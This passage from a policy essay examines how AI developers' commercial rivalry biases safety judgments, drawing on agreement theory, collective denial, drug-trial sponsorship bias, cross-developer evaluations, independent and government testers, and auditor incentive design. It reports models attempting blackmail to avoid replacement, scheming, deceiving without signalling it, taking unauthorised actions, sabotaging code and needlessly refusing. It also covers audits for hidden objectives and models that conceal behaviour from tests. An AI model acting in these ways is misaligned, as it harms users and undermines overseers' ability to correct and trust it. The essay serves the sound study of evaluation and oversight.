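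A signal is more credible if it costs the developer money without giving a rival the lead. A developer could publish results that embarrass it, or support a rule that would hurt it more than its competitors. Amodei's proposed power to block models might qualify, since it would often apply first to whichever company had the most capable model. But it would do Anthropic little harm if the company expected to pass the tests and its rivals to fail. Outsiders also struggle to judge a pause in training unless the developer lets someone confirm what it stopped and for how long. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes voluntary actions that Anthropic has taken towards the laws it wants. Readers can judge each action by asking whether a company that cared only about profit would have done the same.

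Even a large sacrifice shows only that a developer believes its warning, and its commercial interests may have shaped that belief. A promise to publish the result of a test, whatever it is, is better evidence of whether the warning is true. Microsoft could pay an outside group to run the matched-model experiment on Anthropic's constitution and agree in advance to publish the findings. That promise would hurt Microsoft much more if Suleyman was wrong than if he was right.

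## How competitive interest bends sincere judgement

A developer's staff may weigh the evidence on a rival's safety method in good faith and still misjudge the method in a way that suits their employer. In theory, though, two honest developers who know each other's views shouldn't disagree widely for long, so a lasting safety dispute needs an explanation.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start with the same prior, update it correctly, and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates of a probability, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. A prior is the probability someone gives to something before seeing any evidence. The estimates are common knowledge when each person knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

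Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds. The other gets tails and puts it at one-third. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one-half.

If each person may have tossed the coin several times, one exchange of estimates may not be enough, because someone who announces two-thirds might have seen a single head, or three heads and a tail. The people involved then have to revise their estimates and announce them again until they agree.

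Two people can also know each other's estimates and still disagree. In another of Aumann's examples, one person's estimate is one-half and the other's is one-third, and each knows both figures. Their disagreement can persist because the second person isn't sure that the first knows the one-third estimate.

Developers A and B could make their estimates common knowledge by stating them to each other, but Aumann adds that they would have to trust each other. If A says that B's method has a 20 percent chance of causing disaster, B learns little if it suspects A of exaggerating to win customers. Two honest developers can therefore disagree indefinitely if neither believes the other is honest.

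### What could keep honest developers apart

Even if A and B trust each other, different priors can leave them far apart after they see the same test result. Suppose A starts out thinking there is a 2 percent chance that A's method is unsafe, and B starts at 50 percent. A result that is five times as likely from an unsafe method as from a safe one raises A's estimate to about 9 percent and B's to about 83 percent, and both have updated correctly. The result would have to be 49 times as likely from an unsafe method to bring A up to 50 percent.

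The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for different estimates. On his view, A's and B's priors differ only because their staff have learned different things. Aumann thought that disagreement between people who respect each other was some evidence against this view.

Evidence that one developer keeps secret can also prolong the dispute. In the theorem, people can learn from each other's estimates without seeing the evidence behind them, but real developers rarely announce and revise precise estimates repeatedly.

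The remaining explanation is faulty reasoning. Aumann notes that people who respect each other's abilities may still suspect each other of systematic bias, but his agreement theorem gives no way to tell who is biased. If developer A is reasoning badly and developer B is reasoning well, each sees a rival that refuses to change its mind. Agreement wouldn't prove them right either, since two developers with the same mistaken prior would also agree.

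### Why denial can spread

The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to Aumann that people may disregard information because it is unpleasant. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) reviews later experiments that support this. When people learned how they ranked on an IQ test, they revised their opinions of themselves too little after bad news and closer to the correct amount after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact rank. In another experiment, researchers assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price. The participants' predictions of that price varied with what they stood to gain, even though they had a financial incentive to be accurate.

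Bénabou also cites a study of people who worked in mortgage securitisation, the business of turning home loans into tradable investments. Mid-level managers in that business were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They were risking their own money, which suggests they believed in the housing market their products depended on.

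Bénabou uses a model to explain when this kind of denial spreads through a group. In it, people working on a joint project all receive the same news about it. Each can face bad news or explain it away, and then decides whether to carry on. They care about the final result and about how hopeful or anxious they feel while waiting for it.

Suppose that if everyone carries on, the project is worth 100 to each person in good conditions and −100 in bad ones. Before any news, the chance of good conditions is 80 percent. A person's own choice accounts for one-fifth of their result, and the average choice of the others accounts for four-fifths. Carrying on takes effort equivalent to a loss of 10. While waiting, people feel hope or dread worth a quarter of the result they expect.

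Now bad news arrives. The table gives one person's total payoff.

| | Face the news | Deny it |
|---|---|---|
| **Others face it and stop** | 0 | −5 |
| **Others deny it and carry on** | −100 | −95 |

In either row, denial costs a person 30, made up of 10 in effort and 20 in damage from their own choice to carry on. What changes is the emotional relief. If the others stop, someone who denies the news gains 25 in hope, which isn't worth the cost. If the others carry on, someone who faces the news loses 80 and suffers another 20 in dread. Denial replaces that dread with 15 in hope. The relief is then 35, which is more than the cost. (The hope is only 15 because people in a group that habitually denies bad news can't fully trust their own optimism.)

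The example therefore has two equilibria, one where everyone faces the news and one where everyone denies it. The second leaves each person 95 worse off. Bénabou calls the mechanism "Mutually Assured Delusion".

Both equilibria are possible, for some strength of hope and dread, when

(1 − *q*)(*H* − *L*) < (1 − *a*)(−*L*)

where *q* is the chance of good conditions, *H* and *L* are the project's values in good and bad conditions, and *a* is the share of the result that depends on a person's own choice. Here the left side is 40 and the right side is 80. If the others' choices accounted for less than 40 percent of the result, the condition would fail.

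Denial doesn't spread when other people's optimism helps. A sports team may do better when its members ignore a poor forecast, so a player whose teammates stay hopeful finds the truth easier to face. Bénabou expects collective denial mainly in ventures with a large upside and a small chance of disaster, especially those that use new and complex technology, and among people who can't easily leave. He also finds that denial tends to pass from leaders to subordinates, because a manager's delusions usually hurt a worker more than a worker's delusions hurt a manager.

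### Rivals' recklessness and faith in one's own method

Bénabou doesn't discuss AI, so applying his model to developers is an inference. Suppose new evidence suggests that no existing method will control much more capable systems. If A thinks its rivals would stop too, it can accept the evidence and lose only its investment. If A thinks B will carry on, accepting the evidence means expecting a disaster that A can do little to prevent. A's staff would find it much more comforting to believe that their own method works and will be ready first.

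If B is reckless, or A merely believes it is, A could therefore become less willing to see faults in its own method. This would also increase the saviour premium. If the damage is 100 and A overrates its own chance of success by 10 percentage points, its premium rises by 10.

Bénabou's model explains A's confidence in its own method better than its alarm about B's. The workers in the model all deny the same bad news. If A's staff were only looking for comfort, they could also believe that B's method was safe. Their fear of B must have another source, such as real evidence or the commercial advantage of having a rival that seems dangerous. The model is also hard to reconcile with chief executives publicly putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. If they are in denial, it must be about something narrower, such as how much their own company adds to the danger.

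Employees may also have chosen their company because they already agreed with it. Bénabou mentions an economic model in which managers with a strong vision attract workers who share it. The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic did so mainly because of their views on safety, so they held those views before they had a financial interest in Anthropic.

An experiment could help separate loyalty from these older differences. Researchers could give safety staff at both companies the same test records from both companies' models, and tell only half of the staff which company each record came from. If A's and B's staff disagreed only when they saw the names, loyalty or interest would be the likely cause. If they disagreed just as much without the names, different priors would be more plausible. The researchers would have to remove other clues to a record's source, such as the model's writing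 style.

Bénabou argues that organisations should protect dissent before bad news arrives, because afterwards everyone may prefer not to hear it. His examples include protecting whistle-blowers and appointing devil's advocates. In the numerical example, a group that could commit to facing the news would avoid the loss of 95. A developer could protect dissent among its own staff, but it would gain less from doing so if it expected its rivals to stay in denial.

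### Drug companies that test their rivals' products

Drug companies often pay for trials that compare their own product with a competitor's, and medical researchers have studied the results for decades. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) took the published summaries of 30 company-funded comparisons of newer antipsychotic drugs and replaced the drugs' names with letters. Two doctors who didn't know who had paid for each trial then judged which drug the summary favoured. They agreed every time, and in 27 of the 30 cases they picked the sponsor's drug. The title describes the resulting circle, in which each of the three drugs beats the next.

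Two other members of the team searched the full reports for choices that could have helped the sponsor, such as the dose. The manufacturer of risperidone tested it at 2 to 6 milligrams a day, while competitors consistently used more, up to 12 in some trials. Above 8 milligrams, the drug causes more side effects without working any better. Trials of olanzapine often stopped at 15 milligrams, although 20 was the most effective dose.

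The choice of patients could also affect a trial's result. Risperidone had been on sale for years before some of its competitors, so a trial might include people whom it had already failed to help. Researchers rarely reported whether they had excluded such patients. In some trials, a new drug counted as equivalent if it achieved just over 60 percent of its competitor's effect. Authors also described favourable results in detail but mentioned unfavourable ones only briefly at the end, or left them out.

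Heres and colleagues considered most of these choices subtle and saw no sign of intent to mislead. They also couldn't prove that any particular choice had changed a result. Company-funded trials often had better methods than independent ones, which tended to be small.

The pattern extends beyond psychiatry. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined findings from 75 papers. Those papers compare more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 percent of company-funded ones would.

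Standard quality checks didn't explain the difference. Company-funded studies did as well as others on most checks and better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing which treatment each patient gets), but their conclusions matched their own results less often. An AI safety test could likewise follow every item on a checklist and still favour the developer that paid for it.

### How much of the pattern is bias

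Companies may simply pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found results that favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding, but also in 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding, so a high success rate by itself is weak evidence of bias.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same pairs of drugs but had different sponsors. For example, the manufacturer of the antidepressant Effexor paid for 14 trials against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's measured advantage over the others in its trial was about 50% larger when its manufacturer was involved.

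Oostrom attributes most of this effect to unpublished trials. Companies were more likely to publish a trial when their own drug did well, and her rough calculations suggest that this accounts for between half and nine-tenths of the effect. The features of trial design she could measure, including dose and length, explained only about 4 percent, though that estimate is very uncertain. The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Other reporting rules and habits changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

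Oostrom found no statistically significant effect for antipsychotics alone, the drugs that Heres and colleagues studied. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* reached a similar result with 78 trials and 13,558 patients. Its researchers decided in advance which outcome to compare, and sponsorship made a significant difference for only one pair of drugs. Leaving out the company-funded trials didn't change the main findings. In two trials that aripiprazole's manufacturer sponsored, the drug did worse than olanzapine.

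These findings are compatible with the lopsided summaries, because a company can report accurate numbers and still emphasise the ones it likes. A reader who goes straight to a measure chosen in advance may avoid most of this bias, but that doesn't help with trials the company never published.

### The same choices in an AI safety comparison

A developer that compares its model with a rival's faces similar choices. The table gives possible equivalents, not documented cases.

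| Choice | In a drug trial | In an AI safety comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Giving the rival's drug at an unsuitable dose | Running the rival's model without its usual safety filters |
| Comparator | Choosing a weak competitor | Comparing a new model with a rival's old one |
| Entry criteria | Including patients whom the rival's drug has already failed | Using prompts already known to defeat the rival's model |
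| Endpoint | Measuring a side effect that the sponsor's drug rarely causes | Counting only the failures that the developer's own method targets |
| Margin | Accepting 60 percent of the competitor's effect as equivalent | Calling two models equally safe despite a large gap in failure rates |
| Reporting | Giving unfavourable results one sentence | Putting unfavourable tests in an appendix |
| Publication | Leaving a disappointing trial unpublished | Keeping a disappointing test inside the company |

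The choice of which behavior to measure could be enough to make either developer's model look safer. Suppose A's model resists shutdown in 1 percent of tests and lies about its work in 6 percent, while B's model resists in 4 percent and lies in 2 percent. A can truthfully report that its model resists shutdown a quarter as often as B's, while B can report just as truthfully that its model lies a third as often as A's.

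In the dispute over Claude, Microsoft would want to count how often a model claims feelings or rights, while Anthropic would want to know how a model behaves when no rule covers the situation. Each company could sincerely regard its own measure as the important one, because it chose its safety method based on its theory of what makes a model dangerous.

Selective publication requires even less effort. If two models are equally safe and chance alone decides which does better in a test, a developer that runs five independent tests has a 97 percent chance of at least one result that favours its model. If it publishes only such results, the public won't see its unfavourable ones.

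AI safety tests also have a source of bias with no close equivalent in drug trials. Developers often use a language model to grade other models' answers, and the grader may come from the same family as one of the models it is grading. Suppose developers A and B each have a model that gives harmful answers 5 percent of the time. If a grader from A's family misses 30 percent of the harmful answers from A's model but only 10 percent of those from B's, the measured rate will be 3.5 percent for A and 4.5 percent for B. Different language models often choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions, which makes shared blind spots plausible, but that finding did not come from safety grading.

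A grader that gives its own model family higher marks isn't necessarily biased, because that family may be safer. To tell the difference, researchers would need people to grade a sample of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. They could then check whether the grader's mistakes favoured its own family.

### What is known about AI developers' own tests

There is little evidence that AI developers' safety tests favour their own models. AI has nothing comparable to the thousands of drug trials behind the Cochrane review, and the size of the effect in medicine can't be applied to AI. A single favourable comparison, such as Anthropic's between Mythos 5 and other developers' models, could result from a safer model, a test that favours the developer's own model, or both.

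Researchers could measure the bias with a version of Oostrom's method in which each developer designs its own test of the same two models. Suppose developer A's test finds failure rates of 2 percent for its own model and 6 percent for developer B's, an advantage of 4 points for A. B's test finds 3 percent for its own model and 5 percent for A's, an advantage of 2 points for B. If each test is equally biased towards its designer, the true failure rate of A's model is 1 point lower than that of B's, and each test shifts the result 3 points in its designer's favour.

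Oostrom's results suggest that the problem would show most clearly in a direct contest between rivals. The effect of sponsorship was 39 percent of a drug's average measured advantage in comparisons that included at least one trial without a company sponsor. It was 83 percent when she compared only company-funded trials, where companies on both sides had reasons to favour their own drugs. Tests that AI developers have run on each other's models could provide data for a similar study, if enough of the tests used the same model versions and measures.

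Some remedies from medicine would be easy to copy. Heres and colleagues suggest asking the maker of a competing drug to recommend its dose, and A could likewise ask B which settings and safety filters to use with B's model. Developers could also register their tests in advance and publish every result. But if A and B share a mistaken assumption about how dangerous behaviour will appear, both of their tests will miss that behaviour, and comparing the results won't reveal the mistake.

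## Outside auditors, government testers and tests by rivals

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, which no two leading developers had tried before. They published the results in August. A rival has the skill to test a model and a motive to find faults, but it is unlikely to be neutral.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

The tests covered four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4), all of them already public. According to OpenAI (2025), each company relaxed some of the safeguards on its own models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the same public interface as customers. The exchange didn't include training records.

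OpenAI tried to trick the models into revealing passwords and asked them 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. It also ran 100 trials of each of 13 scenarios in which a model might scheme, for example by claiming to have finished an impossible programming task. Anthropic relied more on automation. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, Claude-based agents staged thousands of simulated interactions. Another automated investigator examined each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time.

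| Tests designed by | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web access | Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused far less and made more false statements |
| OpenAI | Scheming | Almost no difference between the companies; o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |
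| Anthropic | Helping with misuse, such as planning attacks | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models |
| Anthropic | Blackmail to avoid replacement | Every model sometimes attempted it |
| Anthropic | Needless refusals in extreme cases | About 4% for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |

Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, and OpenAI found the Claude models slightly better than its own o3 at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user pushed against them. This is mild evidence against a strong bias by either company towards its own models, although each knew that its rival would read the report and could respond.

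Both companies warned against treating the results as a ranking. OpenAI had developed many of its tests by attacking its own models, so the tests may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. In a test where the model had to tutor a student without giving away the answer, OpenAI left out a type of instruction that Claude doesn't support. o3's score rose above 98 percent when that instruction was included. Anthropic used Claude to score many of the answers, and its setup may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

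OpenAI's staff also read the answers to the forbidden questions themselves and concluded that errors by their automatic grader accounted for most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. In one case, the test asked what a prejudiced landlord should tell prospective tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants. The grader made such errors with every model, but more often with the Claude models.

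### Behaviour and training methods

The exercise could show how six models behaved in artificial situations, but not which training method was responsible, because the models also differed in size, age and training data. In OpenAI's scheming tests, models from the same company differed more than the companies did. o3 did well and o4-mini did poorly, while Sonnet 4 did well and Opus 4 did poorly when it reasoned before acting. Anthropic reports that in a later study of more than 300,000 scenarios, even models from one company often responded very differently.

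One of OpenAI's observations came closer to a dispute about methods. When o3 was about to lie, its written reasoning usually included a statement that it would, which would help anyone monitoring it. Opus 4 often didn't use words associated with lying, even when it went on to deceive. The difference matters to anyone who worries that training can teach a model to hide its intent, but explaining it would require training records that OpenAI couldn't see.

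The two companies haven't repeated the exercise. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes another agreement they nearly reached. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports secondhand that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons". Microsoft's Suleyman, who has criticized Anthropic, called testing between rivals "the smartest safety idea in months".

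Ehsan suggests several obstacles, though he has no inside knowledge of what stopped this deal. A rival that probes a model learns its weaknesses and can use its answers to train a competing model. A written warning from a rival would also be awkward in court if the developer released the model anyway. Musk, who has proposed something similar, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". Fear of liability would make warnings hard to ignore, which is good for safety, but it also gives a developer a reason never to invite the tests. A rule requiring every developer to accept them would remove the advantage of refusing.

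Meanwhile, developers continue to test rivals' models without a reciprocal arrangement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Anthropic staff, describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Such tests can expose faults in a rival's model, but the rival has no say in how they are designed.

### Independent evaluators

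METR, a nonprofit evaluator, is funded by donations, so no developer pays for its assessments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free access to models.

METR's access has improved a great deal since 2025. For its first Frontier Risk Report, based on an exercise in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could approve which of its secrets METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026, and offers a method for judging "whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment". B has the same suspicion about A when A trains its model's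 reasoning to look harmless.

A developer can still refuse to take part next time. METR relies on the developer for access to its models, though not for money, so access gives the developer some of the power that a fee would. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a system in which developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply they look. Developers may also control what outsiders publish. Under OpenAI's terms for GPT-5, recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran on the released model but needed OpenAI's approval to publish tests of earlier versions. Earlier versions are often more informative about a training method because they show when a behaviour first appeared.

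Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) suggests how much an auditor's access matters. Researchers trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, as an ordinary customer would, and failed. One failure is weak evidence, but the fourth team's access was similar to what OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025.

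Skill is also scarce. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes an evaluator who wanted to check whether a model could exploit unpublished software flaws. Learning of one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include hostile governments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued in the same article that public release is no longer "the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training. This would also help with safety disputes, because snapshots of a model taken during training can link a change in behaviour to a particular stage.

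In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, NPR's Huo (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the evaluators' science and independence. METR has the strongest claim of any existing body to arbitrate between developers that dispute each other's safety methods, but no two developers have agreed to be bound by its findings.

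### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body funded by taxpayers. Its work has already changed one developer's behaviour. During one of its cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026) reports that after this and another incident, Anthropic paused training unreleased models for several weeks. The pause was voluntary, because the institute can't order one. A developer might also question whether a British institute would be neutral about Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

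In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements almost two years earlier. CAISI thus has agreements with both sides of the dispute over Claude's constitution, and this access makes it an obvious candidate for an outside tester.

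The rest of the American system is harder for a losing side to accept. A June 2026 executive order required a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Thirty days is enough for thousands of automated trials, but not for training new models to compare two methods. The government also declined to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026). A company can't check whether a verdict was fair if it can't compare its treatment with the standard others faced.

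The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department used export controls to end public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the Center for American Progress argues that such steps together amount to a licensing system. CAISI belongs to the same department, so Anthropic might doubt that it would get an impartial hearing there. Its rivals have grounds for suspicion too. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two leading developers lobbied to make Meta and SpaceXAI comply with government reviews as well. Equal treatment is a reasonable request, but it also extends the burden to competitors who are behind.

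### The Accord, the industry body and Illinois

Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes it as a commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties. In his model, the accord has no effect on the speed of the race. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by company boards among the commitments. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of turning the commitments into law.

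Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of the Accord's terms as "police yourselves". That description is fair for now, though a company that has publicly promised an external audit will find it embarrassing to skip one. The Accord is less useful in a safety dispute. Microsoft hasn't signed it, so it doesn't cover both sides of the argument about Claude. And an auditor can confirm that a company applied its controls without judging whether its training method will work on future models.

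Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body. One model for it is FINRA, the American regulator that brokerage firms fund and that examines and fines them. Under a similar plan for AI, companies would reportedly fund experts to assess high-risk models. But FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency that approves its rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the three companies intend to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch by early 2027.

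Such a body could pool money and attract skilled staff, but it would struggle to win acceptance. Musk is wary of letting large AI companies lead the rule-making. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, doesn't oppose independent evaluation but rejects industry-wide rules, arguing that competition and legal liability already give companies reason to build safe AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, warned of regulatory capture. If three founding companies judged a fourth company's method unsafe, they would have trouble persuading anyone that competition hadn't influenced their judgment.

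An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* cites a complaint by Alex Bores, a New York legislator, that OpenAI had worked to weaken or block bills requiring outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

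A legal duty to cooperate stops a developer from withdrawing after a bad report, but it doesn't settle what the auditor should measure. If auditors check each company against its own published safety plan, A and B could both pass every year with plans that contradict each other.

### Auditors whose clients choose them

An honest auditor may still go easy on a client. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million a year, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10 to 50 percent. The report costs the auditor $400,000 in expected income from the next year alone. Even if every auditor resists that pressure, developers can keep the ones whose judgements they like and replace the others. If they do, the most lenient auditors will have most of the work after a few years.

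Economists have tested what happens when someone changes these incentives. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group carried on as before. In the other:

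- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee
- independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements put the share at 59 percent. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

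Auditors in the reformed system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups during the same period, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the reform didn't depend on finding more honest people. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

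The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect. The regulator could also punish plants that exceeded the limits by a wide margin, which is probably why the worst polluters responded most. Under the Accord, a truthful report would not lead to such a penalty.

Illinois or an industry body could borrow most of this design. Developers would pay into a common fund, an administrator would choose auditors at random from a qualified list, and a second team would repeat some of the tests. The list would be short at first, because few organisations have the skill. An AI auditor's task is also less clear-cut than taking a reading at a chimney, which a technician can repeat. Nobody can measure how A's method will work on a model that doesn't exist yet. Repeating the tests would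 catch an auditor who misreported or skipped them, but not one who honestly chose the wrong tests.

### Rewards for looking hard

Auditors need to put effort into finding faults as well as report honestly. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market in which private regulators check AI companies and a government decides how to reward the regulators. They warn against paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour. AI companies will learn how thorough each regulator is and adjust their conduct to match, so a thorough regulator will find no unsafe behaviour and earn nothing.

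Suppose, using invented numbers, that thorough checks cost an auditor an extra 10 and each catch earns a bounty of 50. A company behaves safely if its auditor is thorough and cuts corners if the auditor is lax. The thorough auditor therefore finds nothing and loses 10, while a lax auditor, who still catches 20 percent of the unsafe behaviour, earns 0.2 × 50 = 10 on average. Auditors who care about money will stop being thorough, and companies will cut corners.

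Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. Suppose the auditor's fee is 50 and the government discovers half of all missed faults. The thorough auditor now earns 50 − 10 = 40. The lax auditor misses 80 percent of the unsafe behaviour and loses the fee for half of those misses, so it earns only 0.6 × 50 = 30.

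The scheme works in this example only if the government discovers more than a quarter of the misses. In a safety dispute, a missed fault may not surface until a much more capable model exists, and by then it may be too late to withhold anyone's fee.

To learn which auditors are good before a real disaster happens, the administrator could add a deliberately unsafe model to each batch that an auditor examines. The administrator wouldn't identify the planted model, and would withhold the fee if the auditor missed it. If the fee is 50 and a thorough audit costs 10, a thorough auditor that finds 90 percent of the planted models earns 0.9 × 50 − 10 = 35 on average, while a lax one that finds 20 percent earns 10.

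*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of Anthropic's own audits. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. The result is encouraging but limited, because three successes out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 37 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate was above 80 percent would take 14 successes out of 14. The saboteurs also hadn't learned to conceal what they were doing, and concealment is what people on both sides of a safety dispute fear most.

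### A test that A and B could design together

No existing body meets all four conditions for an arbiter, but A and B could combine the useful parts of several. Scientists who disagree sometimes design an experiment together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean, a practice that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. For two developers, it might work like this:

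1. Each company writes down what it predicts about both methods and what it will do after each possible result.
2. Each applies its own training method to the same openly available base model, at several sizes, as in the matched-model experiment suggested for Claude's constitution. Neither has to hand over its best model.
3. Each designs half of the tests and chooses the settings for its own models. The third party writes the final questions and keeps them secret, so neither company can train its models to pass them.
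4. Each supplies planted models, some unsafe and some harmless, including unsafe ones that it has trained to hide their behaviour.
5. A third party, drawn by lot from a list that both accept and paid from a joint fund, runs everything. A second one repeats a random sample.
6. The third party publishes all the results, including the ones that embarrass both companies.

The first step matters most, because A and B can agree on what to do without agreeing on how likely a disaster is. Suppose A thinks its method has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, and B thinks the chance is 60 percent. After the work with planted models, both accept that the tests catch 80 percent of unsafe methods and wrongly fail 10 percent of safe ones. The table shows each company's estimate of the probability that A's method is unsafe.

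| | Before the test | If A's method fails | If A's method passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A's estimate** | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| **B's estimate** | 60% | 92% | 25% |

A and B still disagree widely after either result. But A might promise to stop using the method if its own estimate rises above 40 percent, and B might promise to drop its objection if its estimate falls below 30 percent. Either result would then settle what happens next. They would run the same comparison for B's method.

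Both companies also have a reason to sign. A thinks it has an 83 percent chance of passing, while B thinks A has a 52 percent chance of failing, so each thinks the result is more likely than not to support its view. If a company publicly claims to be sure of its method but refuses such a test, outsiders have some reason to doubt its confidence. It might be refusing for other reasons, such as secrecy or legal liability, so outsiders should ask which parts of the procedure it would accept.

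The agreement depends on both sides trusting the tests. If B thinks an unsafe system would recognise the test and fail only 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers B's estimate that the system is unsafe from 60 percent to just 57 percent, and B will keep objecting. Testing planted models that try to hide is meant to settle this point before anyone tests the real ones. If the third party can't find the planted models, A and B learn before the verdict that their tests can't yet decide the question.

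### Disputes that would remain

The procedure works best when the two methods make different predictions about models that people can build now. It could test Suleyman's claim that welfare language makes a model easier to turn against its developer, but not his claim that such a system may become impossible to control when it is far more capable than people. Results from several sizes of model support only a modest extrapolation, so B could accept that A's method passed at every size tested and still expect it to fail at the next one. The companies could partly deal with this by agreeing to repeat the test at each new level of capability, before release.

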